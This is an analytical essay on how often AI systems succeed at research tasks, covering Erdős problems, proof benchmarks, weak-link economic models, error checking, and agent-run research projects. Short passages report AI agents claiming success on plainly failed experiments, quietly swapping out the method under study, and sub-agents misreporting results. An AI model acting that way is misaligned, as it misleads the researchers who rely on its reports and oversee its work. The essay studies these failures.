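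| Stage | Dropped | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked open | | 700 |
| No answer that the AI verifier thought might be correct | 488 | 212 |
| Too ambiguous for the graders to mark right or wrong | 12 | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 63 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to what Erdős meant | 50 | 13 |
| Solution already in the literature | 8 | 5 |

The success rate depends on which result in this table counts as a success. About 9 per cent of the 700 attempts gave a technically correct answer, 1.9 per cent gave a meaningful one and 0.7 per cent gave one that seemed to be new. Of the five that seemed new, two settled a whole problem and three answered one part of a problem with several parts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns that 13 out of 700 is not a proof-success rate, because it counts solutions that the system found in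 the literature as well as new proofs, and because nobody had established that all 700 problems were open.

The true rate could also be a little higher than these figures. The team used the AI verifier because it had too few experts to grade every answer, so nobody knows whether any of the 488 discarded attempts contained a good proof.

The errors that survived longest concerned what a problem meant or whether its solution was new, not the mathematics. Aletheia worked without the conventions of Bloom's site and often used the wrong meaning of a technical term, which could make a problem trivial. In other cases the website, or Erdős himself, had stated the problem wrongly. The team spent the most effort checking whether each solution was already known, and during that work the number of new solutions fell from nine to five. It may have fallen again since, because Quanta Magazine's *Why the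 Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports four new solutions and nine old ones.

Feng and colleagues report that none of the five new solutions would justify a research paper by itself, according to their experts, and that some were no harder than exercises for graduate students. One of them, on problem 1051, led to a research paper after mathematicians and AI systems generalised it together. The right expert could easily have solved any of the five, but experts are short of time, and few would search hundreds of obscure questions for the handful that are easy. An AI system can do that, which is the strongest case for tolerating its failures.

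### Tao's estimate and the easy end

The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar argument in a social media post (Tao, 2026). In January 2026, he estimated that the true success rate of AI tools on Erdős problems was "a percentage point or two", and said that even this gives an impressively large number of contributions, since more than 600 problems are still open. One to two per cent of 600 is six to twelve problems. He based the estimate on *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both failed and successful attempts. Its reviewers can accept an answer or label it incorrect, trivial, already known, or a technicality that satisfies the wording but misses the intended problem.

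According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, Tao estimated that 1 to 2 per cent of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal human help. That figure is a share of problems, not the chance that one attempt at a typical problem succeeds, so putting 2 per cent into the formula would wrongly suggest that a hundred attempts should solve a typical problem 87 times out of 100. Tao also wrote in his post that the successes were overwhelmingly at the easy end and that the median problem was not yet within reach. The situation he describes is much closer to the last row of the table of 100 problems than to the first.

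*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also describes the Erdős problems that AI systems solved that January as low-hanging fruit. Problem 397, for example, turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Tao pointed out a selection effect as well. People run autonomous AI systems on a long list of neglected problems because it takes little effort, and neglected problems often have simple solutions.

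AI systems were not limited to the easy problems for long. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Quanta Magazine quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers as saying that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had written it. AI systems still solve easy problems more often than hard ones, but Tao's figures apply to the models of January 2026.

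### What happened when Epoch tried again

Bloom had long complained that his list was a poor test of AI systems because its problems vary so much. He therefore chose 68 conjectures that he thought especially interesting and difficult. All were open in August 2026, and a human who solved any of them could expect to publish in a high-level journal. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports how five AI models did when Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave each of them one attempt at every conjecture. An attempt could cost up to $300 and last up to 72 hours, and it counted only if the model produced a proof or disproof that passed a Lean check.

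A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 per cent. The other four models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. At $300 an attempt and a 3 per cent success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. Adamczewski and Bloom say this may be modest for an important open problem.

They then let Astra try again, often with a larger budget and sometimes with a different set-up. These later attempts, which were not part of the benchmark, are rare evidence of what happens when a system tries the same hard problems repeatedly. The table also includes the original attempts.

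| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

If every attempt at every problem had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the odds against Astra solving problem 74 in all six attempts would be more than a billion to one. Astra was able to solve problems 74 and 126, and one attempt at each was enough. The benchmark score of 3 per cent is therefore a poor guide to Astra's chance on any given problem.

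Problems 1, 548 and 571 seem to better support the view that making more attempts helps. However, every success on these three cost more than the $300 limit. The successes may have come from longer attempts rather than more of them, and a hundred attempts that all stopped at $300 might all have failed.

The 172 failures were spread over 56 problems, or about three attempts at each, which is too few to tell whether Astra could solve them with more attempts. If Astra had a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row 94 per cent of the time. Some of the 56 may be like that, in which case a hundred more attempts would probably solve them, while Astra may have no chance at all of solving others. Making a hundred attempts at each to find out would cost about $1.7 million, even at $300 an attempt. Epoch had already spent over $220,000 to solve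 five problems, or about $44,000 for each, although part of that went on solving the same problems again.

### Attempts that can never succeed

If p is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. p can be zero because no solution exists. Adamczewski and Bloom mention another Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in which an AI system must construct a mathematical object, such as a graph, with certain properties. Its makers estimate that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems have no solution of the required kind. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this difficulty by accepting a disproof as well as a proof, though neither may exist within Lean's axioms.

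A check can also put a solution out of reach by requiring more work than the mathematics itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture. The original disproof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's standard library. A system with $300 to spend could have the right idea in every attempt and still fail because it couldn't afford to formalize the proof.

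Which problems are hopeless also depends on the system. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release that month of more than 700 manuscripts by an unreleased model. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi reports that the company mostly used a single prompt and that the model needed about three hours of computing for each solution it found. The extra solutions seem to come more from a better model, with a higher p, than from a larger n. For someone whose system has failed a hundred times, waiting a few months for the next one may be wiser than paying for a thousand more attempts.

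### Searching with a score

A failed proof attempt in Lean gives a system almost nothing to build on, since the checker only accepts or rejects the proof. Outcome-gradable tasks give more feedback because a computer can automatically score each result against a fixed measure. For example, a mathematician might want to place as many points as possible on a grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Finding a good arrangement is hard, but a short program can test every set of three points and then count the points.

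In January 2025 Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University began working on such problems with Adam Wagner and Bogdan Georgiev of Google DeepMind. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes their system, AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini to write Python programs that may be hundreds of lines long. It improves the programs with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the ones that score best, varies them, and scores the results. The four mathematicians tried a new problem every day or two for a few months.

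Selecting improvements along the way can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a good program needs three separate improvements, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in any one attempt. A system that starts afresh every time needs all three at once, which takes a million attempts on average, while one that keeps each improvement when it appears and then looks for the next needs about 300. This works even if most variants are useless or fail to run, because the score removes them before anyone has to look at them.

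This works only if the score rises with each improvement. If a program scores nothing until all three are in place, evolution has no partial progress to select, and the system again needs a million attempts. A famous conjecture that nobody has come close to proving may well be like that. The score must also measure what the mathematician wants, since the search will favour whatever earns points.

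Both kinds of search are sensitive to how the prompt is worded. Gómez-Serrano found that AlphaEvolve did better with some encouragement in the prompt. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two amateurs who solved several Erdős problems with GPT-5.2, told Quanta Magazine that the model made little headway when they said a problem was unsolved, so they described the problem as easier than it was. OpenAI's prompt for the October results told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open. A hundred attempts with a discouraging prompt may all fail for the same reason, in which case they are not independent.

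### Protein design

Biologists who use AI to design proteins test the candidates in a laboratory. For example, a model generates many new proteins that might bind to a molecule on the surface of a virus, and researchers make some of them and measure which ones bind. Most candidates usually fail. Published hit rates run from well under 1 per cent to several tens of per cent, depending on the target, the design method and what the researchers count as a hit.

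Laboratories often test candidate proteins on plates with 96 wells. If each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of binding, a full plate gives at least one hit 62 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, it almost always does. If only one protein binds, testing the other 95 takes some money and a few days' work, and they can then be ignored.

The limits are much the same as in mathematics. A hit rate averaged over several targets can hide one target that no design will bind, and testing more designs will not help with that target. Laboratory tests are also slower and more expensive than a computer's checks, so a laboratory cannot make up for a hit rate of one in a million by testing more. A drug company also wants to know whether a protein that binds is stable and safe, which a binding measurement does not show.

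### Failures that nobody reports

All these calculations need the number of failures as well as successes, but for many of the best-known AI results, nobody outside the company knows how many attempts failed. Tao explained in his January post that people and companies have little reason to say when their AI tool makes no progress on an open problem, and that reports of failure are less likely to spread on social media than reports of success. Suppose fifty groups each try a different problem with a 2 per cent chance of success. On average, one will succeed, and if only that group announces its result, the public will hear nothing of the forty-nine failures.

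Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture to that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, adds that companies often do not disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used or how much help humans gave. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI published new results on ten research problems. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens (the units of text by which it charges) needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them. If there were ninety, each at a similar cost, the ten solutions would have cost ten times as much.

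The October release was somewhat more informative. According to thezvi, OpenAI had asked the model to try about 4,000 problems, and the 722 manuscripts fell into 372 families of related results. If each family stands for roughly one problem, the model succeeded on about one in eleven. That is several times Tao's estimate from January, though the comparison is rough because the two lists of problems were different. OpenAI later withdrew three of the manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs.

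Even a full count of failures covers only the problems that somebody chose to try. First Proof, a project that Tao discusses in the same essay, tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not posted online. In its second round, at least one of four systems produced a passing solution to seven of the ten problems. A few months later, Astra's success rate on Bloom's list was 3 per cent. The First Proof problems were easier, since each had a known and fairly short proof, and four systems tried each one. If the systems had been equally good and their results independent, they could have solved seven in ten problems between them with a success rate of 26 per cent each.

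## The view that a research project fails at its weakest step

The success rates for Erdős problems treat each attempt as a single event, but most research projects have many steps. A researcher picks a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it, analyses the data and writes up the result, and a bug in the code can make everything after it worthless. When every step has to be right, even a low error rate per step is a problem. A system that gets 95 per cent of steps right will get a twenty-step project right only about a third of the time.

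### Kremer's O-ring theory

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, seals called O-rings, malfunction. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) takes its name from the accident and models production in which a product needs many tasks and a mistake in any of them can destroy most of its value. A worker's quality, q, is the average share of the product's full value that remains after that worker has done the task. Expected output is proportional to all the workers' qualities multiplied together.

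Kremer assumes that workers make their mistakes independently, and that a firm cannot replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. Small differences in skill then produce large differences in output. A product that needs twenty tasks keeps 36 per cent of its full value on average if every worker has a q of 0.95, and 82 per cent if every worker has a q of 0.99. Kremer used this to help explain why workers in rich countries produce so much more than workers in poor ones.

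In Kremer's model, a q of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the job perfectly 95 per cent of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or one who always does it slightly badly, so that the product keeps 95 per cent of its value. Average output is the same either way, but the difference matters a lot to somebody who runs many projects and keeps only the best. A team of twenty workers of the first kind produces a perfect result about one time in three, while a team of twenty of the second kind never does. In a strong-link problem, errors that ruin a few projects completely are therefore less harmful than small flaws in all of them.

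Kremer also considers work done in stages, where people can spot a mistake before putting more work into the product. One of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas and another would paint most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. Firms should put their best workers on the last stages, because a mistake there destroys the most work. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could give the early stages of a project to an unreliable AI system and keep the late ones for people. But this works only if someone notices an early mistake at once, and a badly chosen question or a weak experimental design may look fine until the project is nearly over.

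### How errors multiply

A chain of k independent steps, each right with probability p, succeeds with probability p^k, because every step must be right. With twenty steps that are each 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance of success is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent.

| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
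| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent lets a system complete about five times as many steps with the same chance of success. The system has an even chance of completing about 14 steps at a 5 per cent error rate, and about 69 steps at 1 per cent.

The formula underestimates the success rate if errors cluster. Suppose a system gets every step right in the 95 per cent of projects it understands and every step wrong in the rest. Its error rate is 5 per cent per step, but it completes 95 per cent of its projects. The formula also underestimates success when an error does not affect the result, such as a wrong page number in a proof's citations.

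### Adding a check to every step

Now suppose a check follows each step. It catches 90 per cent of errors and never rejects correct work, and the system redoes the step whenever the check catches an error. Out of 1,000 attempts at a step, 950 are right and pass. Of the 50 wrong ones, the check catches 45 and misses 5. So 955 attempts pass, and 5 of those are wrong, an error rate of 0.52 per cent. Results that pass after a redo have the same error rate, so each step ends up right with a probability of 99.48 per cent. The probability that all twenty steps are right is 0.9948^20, or 90 per cent.

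If the error rate is e and the check catches a share c of errors, the error rate after checking is e(1 − c)/(1 − ec). When e is small, this is roughly e(1 − c), so a check that catches 90 per cent of errors reduces the error rate to just over a tenth of its original value.

Redoing the failed steps adds very little work, since the system performs about 21 steps instead of 20. The checks themselves may add more. One way to reduce checking is to check only the finished project and start over whenever it fails. The next table compares the options, again assuming a check that catches 90 per cent of wrong results.

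| | Chance that the accepted result is right | Steps performed, on average | Checks, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 36% | 20 | 0 |
| One check at the end | 85% | 47 | 2.4 |
| A check after every step | 90% | 21 | 21 |

A single check at the end works surprisingly well, but the system has to do more than twice as much work. The comparison also overstates how well a final check works, because a wrong step is usually harder to find in a finished project than right after someone has taken it.

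All these figures assume that the system has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting a step right each time it tries. If it cannot do the step at all, every attempt is wrong, but each has a 10 per cent chance of passing the check, so a wrong result gets through after ten attempts on average. A system that keeps trying until something passes can therefore turn a step it cannot do into an unnoticed error. It is safer to limit the number of attempts and then call in a person.

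### Where to put the checks

Economists have recently applied Kremer's idea to AI, but they write about firms and jobs in general, so applying it to errors in research extends their work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who hands several consecutive steps to an AI system and checks only the last. In one example, a data scientist defines a business question, has the AI fetch the data, build the analysis and draft a report, and then checks the report and presents it. Giving the AI another step doesn't add to the worker's checking, but it makes the AI less likely to complete all the steps without a mistake.

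The best arrangement can change suddenly as AI improves. Suppose a block has three steps, the AI's work takes no time, and a person needs an hour to check any output and never gets it wrong. If each step succeeds with probability q, checking every step takes 3/q hours on average and checking only the end takes 1/q^3. At a success rate of 50 per cent, checking every step takes 6 hours and checking only the end takes 8. At 80 per cent, they take 3.8 and 2.0 hours. Checking only the end becomes faster above about 58 per cent, so a system that crosses that threshold should suddenly lose most of its supervision. Demirer and colleagues find that small improvements in AI may change very little until they reach such a threshold, when firms reorganise the work.

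They also found that the steps people give to AI tend to be adjacent, as the model predicts. When the steps suited to AI are scattered through an occupation, people use AI for fewer of them. The evidence is indirect, since they had a GPT model put each occupation's tasks in order. But it suggests that a research project that needs a human decision after every second step will gain much less from AI than one with the same number of decisions at the beginning.

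In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same multiplication rule. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the time saved on the others and does them better. They call this the focus mechanism.

Suppose a researcher has 40 hours for four tasks, and the quality of each rises in proportion to the time spent on it, from 0 to a maximum of 1 at 20 hours. The project's score is the product of the four qualities. With ten hours on each task, every quality is 0.5 and the project scores 0.5^4, or 0.06. If a machine takes over one task and does it at a quality of 0.4, worse than the researcher's 0.5, the other three get more than 13 hours each, their quality rises to 0.67, and the project scores 0.12. If the machine takes over a second task, the score rises to 0.16.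 If it takes over a third, the score falls back to 0.06, because the researcher's one remaining task already had the 20 hours it needed to reach maximum quality.

Using an AI system that makes more mistakes than a person does can therefore still improve a project, as long as the person spends the time saved on something that matters as much. Gans and Goldfarb similarly conclude that nobody can judge the automation of one task without looking at the others. They also find that workers' pay can rise when machines do part of their job, because the remaining tasks become more valuable.

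### Why perfecting most of the links may gain little

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use weak links to estimate how much AI will speed up economic growth. They focus on how much of each task gets done and hardly consider mistakes. In their model, people or machines can do any given task, but no task can fully replace another. The same applies to research tasks, so a shortage of one kind of research work slows the production of new ideas, however plentiful the other kinds become.

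The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is above one, enough of one task can replace another entirely, but if it is below one, every task is essential. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like ingredients in a recipe, and the scarcest one limits total output.

Jones and Tonetti calculate output by raising the amount of each task to the power r, taking a weighted sum, and raising that sum to the power 1/r. Here r is (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity, so r is negative when σ is below one. In that case, as the amount of a task grows without limit, its term in the sum shrinks to zero, and adding more of that task no longer raises output.

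The next table shows how total output changes when some of twenty equally important tasks become unlimited and the others stay the same.

| Tasks that become unlimited | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 2 times | 1.2 times | no change |
| 17 of 20 | 6.7 times | 1.6 times | no change |
| 19 of 20 | 20 times | 2.1 times | no change |

The column for 0.5 also describes how long a project takes when its steps are done one after another. If each of twenty steps takes a day and AI does seventeen of them instantly, the project still takes three days, so it goes 6.7 times as fast. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. That is true at an elasticity of 0.2, but at 0.5 a twenty-day project takes three days, which few scientists would call a modest effect. The argument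 holds only if the elasticity is well below one, and the right number for research is uncertain.

Jones illustrates the point with software, which is about 2 per cent of the American economy. He calculates that infinite software would make the country only 2 per cent richer. He also recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their job includes much besides reading scans.

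In their main simulation, Jones and Tonetti find that automation makes growth accelerate, but slowly. Output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. They warn that the numbers are very preliminary, and that the weakest part of their results is the use of ChatGPT to estimate how fast tasks have been automated. Jones's later slides add a set of simulations in which machines improve at every task as fast as computer chips have. In those simulations, growth reaches 13 per cent a year within a few decades.

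*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* presents an earlier model that combines weak links with strong links. The inputs to production depend on one another, but consumers can easily switch between finished goods, so national income depends disproportionately on the most productive parts of the economy. Research may work the same way, with each project's success depending on its worst step and a field's progress depending on its best projects. If so, Mastroianni and Kremer could both be right. A system that completes 36 per cent of its projects correctly would be very valuable to a field that could identify those projects.

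### Whether the bottlenecks will disappear too

AI optimists accept that bottlenecks exist but doubt that they will last. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a blog post about Jones and Tonetti's paper, raises several objections to the economists' model. The model assumes that new ideas improve productivity across all tasks, but people have strong reasons to aim their inventions at bottlenecks. It also leaves out AI systems that work much as employees do, whose numbers could grow far faster than the human workforce, and AI research that speeds up AI research in particular. Its figures come from more than forty years of data, in which the last few years count for little. The blogger concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

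The objection that inventors will target bottlenecks seems the strongest, since it follows from the weak-link view itself. If one step limits the value of everything else, whoever improves that step will earn the most. Whether they succeed depends on the step. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find that even in an economy that will eventually automate every task, labour's share of tasks shrinks more and more slowly as the last ones are automated.

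Jones and Tonetti accept that the last bottleneck might disappear. In one of their three scenarios, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes, while in another, people keep a few tasks forever and growth falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. The two scenarios look very similar for the next 75 years. So the disagreement is mainly about timing, and a scientist deciding what to delegate this year needs to know which steps AI systems get wrong now.

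### How far a system gets before it fails

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, summarises their reliability on long tasks as a time horizon. A system's 50 per cent horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, cite METR's figure of about 2 hours 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and argue that science requires coherent work over weeks or months.

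A step in a chain needs to succeed more than half the time, so METR's 80 per cent horizon, which is always shorter, is more relevant than the 50 per cent one. If every minute of a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, as the chain formula assumes, the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that would be about 50 minutes, and the 99 per cent horizon would be just over two minutes. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured by METR. If some tasks are much harder for the system than others of the same length, the 80 and 99 per cent horizons will probably be even shorter.

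Systems have improved a great deal since then. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. A change to METR's method in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. If 16 hours is right, the same formula gives about 5 hours at 80 per cent and 14 minutes at 99 per cent. Someone who needs 99 per cent reliability would therefore have to check the system's work about every quarter of an hour, even though it can complete some tasks that take a person two days.

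### AI systems that run whole projects

A more direct way to find the weakest step is to let AI systems run entire research projects and see where they fail. Trehan and Chopra tried this with four ideas in machine learning. They used six AI agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan and evaluate the work, and Anthropic's Claude Code to write programs and papers. Three projects failed. The fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

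They describe six kinds of failure:

- The agents fell back on what was common in their training data, such as outdated software libraries, even when told to use something else.
- They drifted from the plan when it became difficult. In one project, training was so slow that Claude Code replaced the planning method under study with a simpler one, which left nothing of the original idea to test.
- They lost track of earlier decisions as a project grew, and chose new settings that did not match the old ones.
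- They announced success when an experiment had plainly failed.
- They lacked the practical knowledge that papers leave out. One system went on to test its hypothesis although the standard method it was using for comparison had performed 95 per cent below its published level.
- They had poor scientific taste, for instance running an experiment only once when its results depended partly on chance.

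Several of these are chain failures in the strict sense. In another project, one error in reproducing an existing method led the system to simplify the work repeatedly until nothing useful remained. Overexcitement is particularly damaging because the agents were also supposed to evaluate the results, so the weakness that caused an error could also prevent them from catching it. Trehan and Chopra recommend checking every stage against the raw data, not against the agents' own summaries. But they ran each idea only once or twice and counted failures by observation, so their results can't be used to estimate an error rate per step.

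Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist, made similar mistakes. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) lists undeveloped ideas, programs that did not do what the idea required, errors in experiments, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. With the organisers' permission, the researchers submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. One scored high enough to be accepted at the workshop, which took 70 per cent of submissions. The researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

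People picked the most promising outputs at each stage, though they did not edit these papers. One of their tests was whether the code correctly carried out the idea, which is very close to a check after every step. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this selection the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at greater cost, but someone would then have had to find the good one among them.

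### When the engineering works and the research does not

By mid-2026, agents were much better at carrying out experiments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of one unpublished paper each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of computing from Anthropic and separate funds for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

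They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all of the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The main agent caught all five cases in which AI agents working under it misreported results.

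The projects failed because of a few decisions near the beginning. The first agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The second rejected all six approaches it considered, based on small experiments it ran within the first fourteen hours. It then spent the remaining days arguing that no good detector could exist. David Africa, who graded the first paper, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

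Under the chain formula, if nineteen steps each succeed 99.9 per cent of the time and one succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the whole project succeeds 9.8 per cent of the time. Making the nineteen steps perfect would raise this only to 10 per cent, and better engineering would have helped these two papers about as little.

The projects did have checks. Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and this reviewer never accepted a draft. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, although it mixed serious ones with trivial ones and was somewhat too lenient. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less, but never started again with a different approach. The calculation in which checks raise a chain's success from 36 to 90 per cent assumes that a system can do a rejected step properly on the next attempt. These agents often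 could not, so even a good check would only have shown that the paper was still bad.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the experiment. Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. Some of the organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which may have influenced how they designed the tests and interpreted the results. To check whether the model or its set-up caused the failures, they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. GPT-5.6 Sol found better data but spent its whole budget in just over two days, and otherwise failed in much the same way. They have not tested GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable 5, whose abilities in AI research Anthropic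 had deliberately limited.

Comparing the trials suggests that the weakest step has moved from engineering to planning. In Trehan and Chopra's projects, which used models from 2025, the agents often failed to build what they had planned. In Kirgis and colleagues' projects, the agents built what they had planned, but the plan was wrong. This partly supports the optimists, because newer systems largely removed the engineering bottleneck. It also fits the economists' view, because removing that bottleneck did not produce a paper that the experts would accept.

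*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position from experience with a system that has run thousands of rounds of automated research in more than ten fields. The system pairs every agent that produces something with a critic that tries to break it, and the critic uses a different model where possible so that the two are less likely to miss the same errors. Even so, some kinds of failure remained that better instructions could hardly fix. People still choose the questions, set the standards, and settle whatever the critics cannot. If hundreds of projects run at once, those few people's time is likely to become the next weak link.

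## The view that some research results must not be wrong

When a research project fails at its weakest step, it usually wastes the time and money that went into it. Assurance research can do much more damage. Its product is a statement that something such as a drug, a bridge or an aircraft's flight software is safe, and people rely on that statement when they take the drug or board the plane. If the statement is wrong and nobody notices, the research leads to the harm it was supposed to prevent.

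Assurance is therefore a weak-link problem, like food safety in Mastroianni's essay. The bottlenecks that Jones and Tonetti describe slow down useful work, but they don't protect against accidents, because a single faulty part is enough to cause one.

Rejecting a safe drug also does harm, for example to a dying patient like the one in Mastroianni's essay. But researchers can test a rejected drug again, whereas deaths caused by an approved drug can't be reversed.

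### One failure in a billion hours

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, sets a numerical limit on how often the worst failures should happen. A failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the plane, should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. That means it should not be expected to happen even once in the whole service life of all planes of that type.

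In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) do not think this requirement unreasonable, because a plane has many critical systems, each of which could fail. They estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. Their estimate implies roughly 3,300 flying hours a year for each aircraft.

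It is hard to show that a system meets this requirement. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So n trials without a failure show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver damage, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, or 1,000 cases among a million users.

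The next table applies the rule to three of the FAA's categories and shows how long one copy of a system would have to run without failing before an engineer could claim the required failure rate with 95 per cent confidence.

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest rate allowed, per flight hour | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|
| Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
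| Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| Several deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | about 1 in 1 billion | 342,000 years |

Running a thousand copies day and night would cut the last figure to 342 years. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to fail, and that testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce a failure. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

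Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that engineers can simulate far more testing than they could twenty years earlier. But to rely on these tests, engineers have to trust both the simulation and the program that marks each answer right or wrong.

The rule of three assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n, and if they cannot notice a certain kind of failure, a clean record is no evidence about how often it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial's researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

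### Why debugging and backups do not close the gap

Engineers make a program more reliable by fixing bugs as they appear in testing. Butler and Finelli used records of six programs from an earlier experiment to examine whether this would bring software within the aviation standard. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

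The bugs that cause the most failures usually turn up first, and the ones that remain seldom cause any. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

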